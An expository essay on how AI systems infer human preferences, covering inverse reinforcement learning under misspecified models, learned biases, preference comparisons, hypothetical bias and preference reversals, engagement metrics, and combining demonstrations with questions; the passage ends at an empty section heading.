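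Another objection is that people infer each other's preferences from behaviour all the time. If a friend runs for a train and misses it, we conclude that he wanted to catch it, and most onlookers would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this, but their result applies to human observers too. People who agree about such cases must therefore share assumptions about wants and rationality that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a minimal set of them into the learner.

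The choice of assumptions to build into a model of a person is partly a matter of opinion. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Knowing how a person reaches a decision can also help. In one example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is betting as if he has the one hand that beats it. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. An observer who could see the calculation behind her call, and knew what each part of it stood for, could tell which she wants.

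### Whether questions escape the problem

If an observer asks Alice what she wants, her answer is also an action, and the same explanations fit it. She might give that answer no matter what she wanted, or she might always say the opposite of the truth. Her answer is evidence of what she wants only if the observer assumes some link between what people say and what they want.

That link may be easier to defend than a link between wants and actions. A learner can infer that the woman likes room B from her walk through the door only if it knows what she expected to find there and how far ahead she was thinking. To infer it from the sentence "I like room B", the learner has to assume that she understood the question, knows what she likes and is willing to say. These assumptions fail in different situations. Alice has a reason to lie if Bob can hear her, and Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence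 that the order of questions affects how people describe their own values.

A learner has to start with some assumption about what is reliable. It can assume the answers are and use them to work out which actions were mistakes, or assume the actions are and use them to check the answers.

### Errors that do no harm

In practice, researchers assume a planner and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how close it has to be. Suppose a person with reward function R follows the policy g(R), while the learner assumes a different model f. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate ask when R′ has the same best policies as R, and when it ranks all policies in the same order.

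| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Softmax choice | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

A softmax learner finds rewards whose Q values reproduce the observed probabilities, so the most frequent action in each state gets the highest Q value. If that action is always the best one for the person, the learner has the right policy, even if the person doesn't follow the softmax formula. For example, suppose someone takes the best action 60% of the time, whether a dollar or a life is at stake. The learner would still find her best policy, but it would wrongly infer that every choice mattered equally to her.

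The condition fails if someone usually takes an inferior action. A student who would rather study but watches television most evenings will appear to prefer television. The condition can also fail without any weakness of will. Suppose that turning left at a junction leads to one route with a total reward of −3, and turning right leads to a choice of two routes with −3.2 each. A maximum entropy driver turns right 62% of the time because more routes lie that way. A learner that assumed ordinary softmax choice would infer that turning right is better by 0.49, although the total reward is 0.2 lower on either of the right-hand routes.

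Skalse and Abate's summary for general readers, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), describes the perfect-choice model as highly sensitive to error, the softmax model as robust to at least moderate error, and the maximum-entropy model as somewhere in between.

### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

All three models fail if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in either can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. In 2022 they had presumed that it would cause only a small one. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if they are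 nearly unrelated. Even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one.

The cause is potential shaping, in which a reward moved to a later step has to grow by exactly enough to make up for discounting. If the learner has the wrong discount factor, the compensation is slightly off, and the resulting error is large when the moved reward is large enough.

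In the two rooms, the woman's true rewards are 0.5 for staying, 0 for going and 1 for each step in B. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91 instead of the true 0.9, rewards of 0.5 for staying, −50 for going and 5.93 for each step in B fit her behaviour perfectly. At 0.91, going is worth 10.0 and staying for one step first is worth 9.6, which gives the gap of 0.4 that her choices show. But if someone corrects the discount factor to 0.9 and keeps the inferred rewards, going is worth only 3.4 and staying for good is worth 5. The assistant would then advise her to stay in A, although going is better for her.

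The assistant still gives the right advice as long as it also plans with 0.91 and nothing else changes, because its two errors cancel. The example also needs a strange reward function, in which she strongly dislikes the door and strongly likes the room. A learner biased toward small rewards wouldn't choose it. Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns the worst case, and they note that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid the problem, provided the true one is still among them.

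But the error is easy to make. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

Wrong transition probabilities can cause similar errors. Suppose a person keeps stepping to the right on a dry floor because she likes moving right. The learner's model treats the floor as slippery, so that each step is equally likely to end in one of three places: straight ahead, or on either diagonal. Under this model, a reward of −1 for ending straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal averages 1, which fits her behaviour as well as a reward of 1 for all three. On the real floor she always ends straight ahead, so the learner may wrongly infer that she dislikes the outcome she keeps choosing.

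Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred ranking. If the commuter pays the toll on 50.1% of mornings and the learner records 49.9%, it infers the opposite preference. With β = 1, the two roads differ in value by only 0.004, so the mistake does her almost no harm. Skalse and Abate's distance does not reflect how small the harm is, because it depends only on how policies compare, not on how much is at stake. But if her choices were extremely inconsistent, even a slight tendency to choose one road could reflect a large difference in value.

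### Learning the bias from data

If the standard models are wrong, a researcher can write down a better one. Evans and colleagues did this for several known biases, inferring the bias and the preferences together. One of these biases is discounting the near future too steeply. Many people would wait 31 days for 110 dollars instead of taking 100 dollars after 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, some take the 100 dollars. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee this change of mind, so he heads for a large reward by a route that passes a tempting smaller one, and stops at the smaller one. A *sophisticated* planner foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the smaller reward.

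Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows a month for a paper that he expects to take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. He underestimated how long the work would take. A learner that attributed his behaviour to steep discounting might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that he can write it again.

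Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself with a neural network. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the person's rewards in some tasks, and it learned the planner from those tasks and applied it to the rest. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal, so it started from an optimal planner and adjusted the planner and rewards together.

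They tested both on simulated people in small mazes. The simulated people used six kinds of planner, including naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones, each with and without softmax noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an assistant earned by planning with the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average over all 12 | Optimal person | Optimal person with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
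| Network, assumes optimal | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network, assumes softmax | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Network, learns both, starting from optimal | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Network, learns both, without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal | 72% | 98% | 9% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximates a planner, which reduced the score by 11 points for the optimal person even when the assumed planner was correct. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the gain from learning the bias. Their results support this for all six people without noise, where the exact planner did best even when the person was biased. With noise, the exact planner did worse than both learning methods for five of the six, often by a wide margin.

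The method without the optimal start illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result. It predicted an optimal person's moves in new mazes better than any other method, getting 72% right compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Anyone choosing a method by how well it predicted behaviour would therefore have picked the one with the worst account of what the person wanted.

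### When a bias helps the observer

If the learner models a person's bias correctly, that bias can reveal preferences that rational behaviour would hide. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole, with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole, whichever reward she prefers. An optimist underestimates the danger and heads for the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows she is optimistic can tell which one it is.

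*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) finds something similar for people who are still learning. Suppose each of two buttons gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she prefers. If she doesn't know it, she will tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit she likes and switch after getting the other, and this pattern reveals her preference.

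In a small simulated grid, people who were learning revealed more about their reward function than people with a fixed softmax policy when their choices were noisy (β = 2), but less when their choices were consistent (β = 10). The benefit depended on the observer knowing which kind of person it was watching. An observer that mistook a learning person for a fixed one, or the reverse, did barely better after 181 trajectories than a blind guess, which gave the true reward function a 4% probability because there were 25 possibilities. An observer that expected learning but was wrong about some details of how the person learned still did well in most cases.

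### How people judge a fragment

Elicitation has its own standard model, and it can also be wrong. When a person compares two fragments of behaviour, the usual assumption is that she adds up the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues proposed another possibility in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In their model, people judge a fragment by its regret, which here means the value its actions lose compared with the best available actions:

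regret of a fragment = the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over its steps,

where V(s) is the value of acting as well as possible from state s.

A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), illustrates the difference with a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the person reaches a goal. Two fragments of two steps each have the same total reward, −2, so the usual model predicts an even split between them. If one fragment moves towards the goal and the other doesn't, most people would presumably prefer the first, as the regret model predicts. Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described people's actual comparisons better, and that the rewards learned with it led to better performance. They had not yet tried the regret model with deep networks.

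In the two rooms, going has a regret of 0 and staying has a regret of 9 − 8.6 = 0.4. Suppose the learner asks the woman to compare one step of each. The usual model, which assumes she adds up rewards, predicts that she picks staying 62% of the time, because staying has a reward of 0.5 and going has a reward of 0. If she judges by regret, she picks going 60% of the time. A learner that uses the usual model will then wrongly infer that walking through the door is itself more pleasant than staying.

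Regret depends only on gaps between Q values in the same state, and potential shaping doesn't change those. So if people judge by regret, comparisons of short fragments can't distinguish the true rewards from the rival ones, in which the door is worth 9 and room B nothing. A step in B has no regret under either set of rewards, since there is nothing else to do there, so 60% of the time she prefers it to a step of staying, whichever set is hers. Under the summed-reward model, her answers to this same question did distinguish the two sets.

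A learner that mistakes negative regret for reward assigns 0 to going, −0.4 to staying and 0 to each step in B. Its advice is right while the door is open. Once someone locks the door, pushing it gets a reward of 0 and staying gets −0.4 a step, so the assistant has her push forever. Observing her behaviour led to the same mistake, and asking about single steps no longer prevents it.

Wrong transition probabilities can also distort what a learner infers from answers. A learner that sees only what a user types has to estimate the user's hidden state, such as what they believe, before it can tell what they were comparing. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound the resulting error by a sum in which the part due to having few answers shrinks as more arrive, but the part due to a wrong model of the hidden state doesn't.

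### Differences that people don't notice

A person may split evenly between two options because they are equally good, or because the difference is hard to see. One of two fluent answers to a medical question may contain a subtle but dangerous error. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives each question its own level of attention:

log(P / (1 − P)) = η + β Δ,

where P is the probability that the person picks the first option, Δ is how much better that option would seem after full consideration, β is the attention that the question gets, and η is a habit such as favouring the longer answer. The left-hand side is the *log odds*. In the Bradley–Terry model, β is the same for every question and η is zero.

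Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People attend much more to the difference between B and C than to the others, so the log odds are

A over B: ε, A over C: ε, B over C: 5ε,

for some small number ε. With ε = 0.1, they pick A over B and A over C 52.5% of the time, and B over C 62%. The majority is right about every pair.

A Bradley–Terry learner needs one score for each option. If A beats B by ε and B beats C by 5ε, A should beat C by 6ε, but the answers say ε. With equal numbers of answers for each pair and C's score set to zero, the best fit for small ε satisfies

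2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε,

where a and b are the scores of A and B. The solution is a = 8/3 ε and b = 10/3 ε, so the learner ranks B above A. The fit spreads the discrepancy of 5ε evenly, missing each pair by 5/3 ε, and that is enough to reverse the small lead of A over B.

More answers to the same questions would only make the learner more certain of the wrong ranking. The ranking also depends on which pairs the learner asks about. It would get the order right if it asked only about A against B and B against C, but it would score B and C equally if it asked only about A against B and A against C.

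A richer model can't fix this using the answers alone. Xing shows that, given suitable habits η, any set of rewards fits any set of answer probabilities. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, with attention and habit in place of the planner.

Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Single scores failed to explain 4.2% of the variation in log odds (measured by squared size). If single scores were correct, chance would produce 2.5% on average, and a gap as large as the one observed would arise less than 1% of the time.

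The evidence that attention is the cause is weaker. The data combine votes from many people and prompts, which can produce the same pattern. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where answers are hard to check, but absent for mathematical prompts, where answers are often hard to check too. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakened the result.

Single scores predicted the votes almost as well as possible, losing only 0.0034 bits per comparison. But scores with a small loss can still put the wrong option first. In the example with A, B and C, the best scores do so when ε = 0.1, although they lose only about 0.005 bits per comparison.

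### Why choosing better questions doesn't help

Active learning can avoid questions whose answers are already predictable, but it can't make a person notice something. If the person's habits and attention β are known, the information one answer gives about the gap Δ is β² P(1 − P), which is at most β²/4. Halving the attention cuts this limit to a quarter of its value. To tell whether one option is better or worse by 1 unit with at most a 5% chance of error, a learner needs at least 4 answers when β = 1 and at least 325 when β = 0.1. At β = 0, no number of answers is enough. Xing also proves a limit of this kind for learners that choose each question based on earlier answers.

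A learner that wrongly assumes the person pays full attention may seek out questions on which the answers split evenly. Many selection rules favour these questions because an even split suggests that the person values the options almost equally, but the person may just be guessing. A learner that knows attention is low will avoid these questions because their answers provide little information, and so it never learns about the difference they concern.

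The remedy is to change how people answer, for example by giving them more time or pointing out the passage where two responses disagree. Recording how long they take can also help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but their response times varied with it, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This task had a correct answer, though, and people may slow down for other reasons when asked what they want.

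## Whether people's answers agree with their choices

A questionnaire can replace observation only if people's answers and actions reflect the same wants. Researchers test this by asking people what they would do, then offering the real choice to them or to similar people. The answers and choices often disagree, and it is seldom clear which misrepresents what people want.

### What people say they would pay

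Economists have run this test most often on *willingness to pay*, the most someone would give for something. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure measures it with real money. A participant names a price for a mug, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the draw is no higher than her price, she buys the mug for the amount drawn. Otherwise she keeps her money. Her best strategy is to name the mug's true value to her. If it is worth 6 dollars to her and she says 8, she overpays when the draw is 7. If she says 4 and the draw is 5, she misses the chance to buy the mug for less than it is worth to her.

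In the hypothetical version, she answers the same question but nobody buys anything. Economists call the difference between the two answers *hypothetical bias*. In both versions the participant knows she is in a study and the researcher sets the options, so the comparison measures the effect of real consequences, not the whole difference between asking people and watching them.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay was 1.35, so people typically overstated what they would pay by about a third. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25, and a few very high ones pulled the mean up to 2.60.

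Other reviews also find overstatement but disagree about how much. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, collected 462 ratios of stated to actual amounts, with a median of 1.41 and a mean of 2.11. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated by only 21% on average, while *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports that stated amounts averaged 3.2 times the actual ones. The reviews cover different goods and treat extreme cases differently, which probably explains much of the spread. Some studies find no significant bias. Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025), in *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ*, tested over 2,100 investors in Germany and France, and those making hypothetical choices were not willing to pay significantly more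 than those making real ones.

Researchers can reduce the bias by reading out a "cheap talk" script warning that people tend to overstate, counting a yes only if the respondent is sure of it, or persuading respondents that their answers will affect a real decision. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, found across 131 studies that all three help. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the median ratio was 1.08 with such techniques and 1.58 without them. However, a warning might lower everyone's answers, including those that were already accurate, so the average would be right even though many individual answers were wrong.

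In about 86% of the comparisons in that review, one group answered the question and another made the real choice, so the average can hide differences between people. A ratio of 1.41 could mean that everybody overstates by 41%, or that most people answer accurately and a few name large sums they would never pay. An assistant acting for one person would need to know which. When the same people answered the question and made the real choice, Murphy and colleagues' review found a smaller bias, perhaps because people try to be consistent, but Schmidt and Bijmolt's found a larger one.

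They also disagree about which kind of question produces less bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options than when they named an amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the reverse for consumer goods. Conjoint analysis and similar indirect methods, which infer willingness to pay from choices between products, had about 10 percentage points more bias than direct questions, although marketing textbooks recommend the indirect methods as more accurate.

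### Predicting what one person will do

Health researchers have more often followed individuals. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pooled ten studies that used people's answers to predict whether they would take up a service, such as a vaccination, and then checked whether they did. The predictions were right for 89% of the people who took up the service but only 52% of those who didn't. If 500 out of 1,000 people got a vaccine, a survey with these error rates would predict that 685 would.

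The results varied widely between studies, and the gap between answers and choices has several possible causes. Someone who says she would get the vaccine and then doesn't may have overstated her interest, changed her mind or found the clinic closed. The statistical model that turned her answers into a prediction may also have been wrong.

An assistant often needs to know how a person trades one thing against another. This differs from how much she would pay in total or whether she would say yes. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, explains why the usual tests don't show whether people's answers reveal these trade-offs accurately. Suppose people overstate what they would pay for any coffee by 2 dollars. Their answers are biased, but the difference between an organic and an ordinary coffee is still right. Conversely,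 stated and actual amounts may agree on average while people exaggerate how much they care about the organic label. A researcher has to vary both the label and whether the stakes are real to detect this. None of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed tested whether the trade-offs in people's answers matched those in their behaviour.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A person's answers to two questions can also conflict. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose a bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest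 price at which they would sell each one.

Many students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 showed this reversal for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

In a second experiment, students stated the most they would pay to play each bet. In a third, which used real payoffs, 14 students made each decision three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the final one. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 volunteers played with their own money. A professional dealer ran the game, which took between one and four hours.

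| Participants | Price asked for | Real money | Chose safer bet, then priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, then priced safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Selling | No | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Buying | No | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Selling | Yes | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players | Selling | Yes | 81% | 10% |

Each percentage is a share of the choices named in its column heading. The casino figures are for bets that favoured the player. Players might have overpriced the long shots simply because they wanted to keep the bets and play them, so the casino game also included bets that favoured the house. Here the long shot carried a large possible loss, and players named the amount they would pay to avoid a bet. Of the 112 times that they chose the long shot as the lesser evil, they then offered more to get rid of it 85 times. Someone who only wanted to play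 would have offered less. (This count leaves out about a third of the pairs, mostly those in which players put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other.)

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs of bets, differences in the amount to win affected only the prices, and differences in the amount to lose affected only the choices.

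Mistakes alone could explain the reversals only if people made more of them in one task than in the other. If people made errors equally often in both, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but with the favourable casino bets they occurred 185 and 25 times. Suppose instead that 85% of people really prefer the long shot, and everyone prices the bets accurately but chooses at random. Then 85% of those who choose the safer bet will price the long shot higher, and 15% of those who choose the long shot will price the safer bet higher, which is not far from the casino results. But the students in the first experiment don't seem to have chosen at random. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, with an average of 2.94, and gave equally high ratings to choices that they later contradicted.

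### Whether the question creates the preference

Suppose someone says that the long shot is worth exactly 5 dollars to her and the safer bet exactly 4. Since she prefers 5 dollars to 4, she should choose the long shot. If she chooses the safer bet, either her preferences are circular or her ranking depends on the method of asking. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, notes that either would be a major departure from the traditional theory of rational choice. The theory assumes *procedure invariance*, meaning that equivalent ways of asking should give the same ranking.

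Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct a preference while answering rather than recall one they already have. On this view, a learner that asks someone to price two bets and a learner that asks her to choose between them might each get consistent answers, yet recommend different bets. More data could not correct either recommendation, because she had no ranking of the bets before she was asked.

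Many economists replied that people would settle on stable preferences if they had enough at stake or enough practice. The early evidence was against this. The economists Grether and Plott varied the method in 1979 and still found reversals (Collins and James, 2015). Players in the casino game, which used a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, also had good reason to price carefully. Yet they chose the safer of two favourable bets 47% of the time and priced it higher only 14% of the time.

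Later results are more favourable to the economists. In Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1993), people bid for bets in repeated auctions. After five rounds, their bids mostly agreed with their choices, and the imbalance between the two kinds of reversal disappeared. The fifth round did not give the same result when people priced the bets individually. *Preference Reversals*, by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, re-examined existing experiments and concluded that incentives to state one's true value bring choices and prices closer together. It also found that, with such incentives, a model of stable preferences plus errors fits the data as well as any model could.

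People may learn what they want by bidding in auctions, but they may also just move their bids towards the prices that others pay. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that a little market experience removed the usual preference reversals, while more of it produced reversals in the opposite direction. That is hard to explain if practice only uncovers a fixed preference. Even if practice helps, it helps most with things people buy often, and patients rarely get to practise choosing an operation.

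### What a costly choice shows

Economists still have good reason to give real choices more weight than hypothetical answers. A driver who pays a 4-dollar toll gives up whatever else she could have bought, so she has a reason to think about her choice that she wouldn't have if she were only ticking a box. By the end of the 1950s, most experimental economists were paying participants according to their choices. Fitzgerald explains that they expected real stakes to correct biased averages and make choices less noisy. Several reviews support both expectations, although many of the studies on noise did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

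But someone can choose carefully and still not reveal what she wants. The economist Amartya Sen objected that choices also depend on people's beliefs, the norms they follow and the options open to them. In one of his examples, a dinner guest would like an apple but politely leaves the last one in the basket, though she would take one if there were two. An assistant that learned only from her leaving the last apple would wrongly infer that she would rather have none. Softmax choice can't explain her behaviour, because it makes the odds of taking a particular apple over nothing depend only on the utilities of those two options, not on what else is in the basket. A modeller can fix this by treating "the last apple" as a different outcome from "an apple", but has to know the politeness rule first.

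Beliefs can distort inferences from behaviour just as badly. The drivers on State Route 91 gave answers that valued their time at little more than half of what their behaviour suggested, the opposite of the usual hypothetical bias. Suppose a driver thinks the express lanes save her 20 minutes when they save 10. If she will pay at most 4 dollars, she values a minute at 20 cents, but an observer who uses the true time will infer 40. A questionnaire avoids this error by stating the time saved. Mistaken beliefs could therefore produce a gap of this size even if every answer was accurate. The same gap could arise if drivers had accurate beliefs but understated what they would pay, perhaps hoping to keep tolls low. The two estimates alone can't show which explanation is right.

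A record of someone's choices may not show which options she lacked. Someone who takes the bus every day may love it or may be unable to afford a car, and the record of her trips would look the same. An observer who knows her budget can allow for it, but still can't tell what she would choose if she could afford a car. An interviewer can ask her to imagine having one, although her answer may suffer from hypothetical bias.

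### One more potato chip

Temptation causes a different problem, because a person may disapprove of her choice while she is making it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

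In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control of a user who is looking through posts or videos. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, and the user then continues automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Time spent on any item costs W, the value of doing something else. The visit therefore has two phases:

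- While system 2 is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each.
- After that, she sees another p/(1 − p) items on average because system 1 keeps going, and loses W on each.

If she visits at all, her average session length and utility are

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, she sees 5 items and gains 2.5. If the platform switches to more tempting content with p = 0.5, she sees 6 items but gains only 1.5. If it keeps p at 0 and raises q to 0.833 by showing content that holds her interest, she also sees 6 items but gains 3. An engineer who measures only session length can't distinguish the two changes, even though the first made her worse off and the second made her better off.

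If the platform keeps making its content more tempting, sessions grow to 7.5 items at p = 0.714, where her utility falls to zero. Beyond that point, the expected value of a visit to system 2 is negative, so she stops coming. The engineer sees engagement rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only aim is to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from treating time spent as a measure of what people want. A developer who judged an AI assistant by the length of its conversations would risk the same mistake.

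Some behaviour in the model is still informative. System 2 controls the decision to visit, so a visit shows that the user expects to benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues define the person's real preference as system 2's reflective view. But someone who stays up late watching videos may enjoy it and only feel afterwards that she shouldn't have. Favouring the reflective view is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say every such inference needs.

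### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for a gap like this on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users saw both sets mixed together and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

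The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

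Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. Its choices went against what they said they wanted only for political tweets. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so time spent and stated preference agreed in general but conflicted for politics.

The study compares people's answers with an algorithm's predictions of their engagement, because the researchers did not record which tweets each participant engaged with. The political tweets may have appealed to impulses that users disapprove of, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. But the algorithm may have predicted badly, or users may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy an angry argument. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

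Milli and colleagues then built each user a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's timeline, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they asked for could therefore leave them with a more one-sided view of politics. About half of the twenty or so candidate tweets came from the engagement ranking, though, so users may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

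They also tried a version that broke ties between equally wanted tweets according to whether the tweets expressed hostility towards an out-group. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. The users' answers had not distinguished between the tied tweets, so the improvement came from a goal the researchers added.

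## Combining observation with questions

A learner that both watches and asks has to express actions and answers in the same terms before it can combine them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does or says as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for a trajectory. The person makes a softmax choice between them:

P(c) = exp(β G(c)) / Σ exp(β G(c′)),

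where G(c) is the return of the trajectory that option c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options. They call this *reward-rational choice*. With two options it is the Bradley–Terry model. If the options are all the possible trajectories and nothing depends on chance, it is the 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL.

### Knowing what the options were

In a comparison, the learner showed the person both options, so it knows what they were. In most other cases it has to guess.

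| What the person does | Options the learner assumes | Trajectory each option stands for | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The clip itself | She may not have watched both to the end |
| Demonstrates a task | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself | The controls may rule some of them out |
| Pushes a robot's arm | Every push she could have given at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position | She may care only about that one position |
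| Switches a robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or finishing the planned path | She may not know what the robot was about to do |

Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead the learner to a worse reward function. Suppose a household robot is carrying tea to a guest, and its owner switches it off before it reaches a white rug in its path. Delivering the tea is worth 3 and stopping is worth 0. Crossing the rug carries a penalty of either 1 or 5, and the learner initially assigns these equal probability. With β = 1, the owner would switch the robot off 12% of the time if the penalty were 1 and 88% of the time if it were 5, so the learner's probability that the penalty is 5 rises to 88%.

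Suppose the learner believes she could also have pushed the robot onto a path around the rug, worth 2.5. That would have been her best option at either cost, so the model gives switching off a probability of only 5% or 8%, depending on the cost. The learner ends up 61% sure that the cost is 5, and may start to doubt that she wanted the tea delivered. But if she was across the room with only a remote control, she couldn't have pushed the robot, and the first calculation was right.

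The options also affect how a learner should interpret instructions. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

To combine several observations, the learner multiplies their probabilities, giving each kind of observation its own β and set of options. If one misunderstanding affects both the person's demonstration and her answers, the learner counts the same evidence twice, as with repeated answers.

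### How much each observation can carry

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a comparison of two options gives at most 1 bit of information. A demonstration can give far more. One with 20 steps and four possible actions at each step is one of 4²⁰ sequences, or about a trillion, so it could give up to 40 bits.

In practice, watching someone walk gives much less information than the number of steps suggests, because most steps are predictable from the first few. Once someone is clearly walking to the kitchen, the rest of the walk adds little. If the learner only needs to know which of eight places the person prefers, the whole walk can't give more than 3 bits, and three error-free yes-or-no answers could provide the same information. A question with more than two possible answers can give more than 1 bit. Choosing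 the best of four options gives up to 2 bits, and Bıyık also covers rankings and questions about how much better one option is.

Errors reduce the information further. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. If one trajectory has a return 10 higher than another, then under their model a person is only 1.2 times as likely to demonstrate the better one as the worse one, but about 22,000 times as likely to pick it in a comparison.

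### Demonstrations first, questions second

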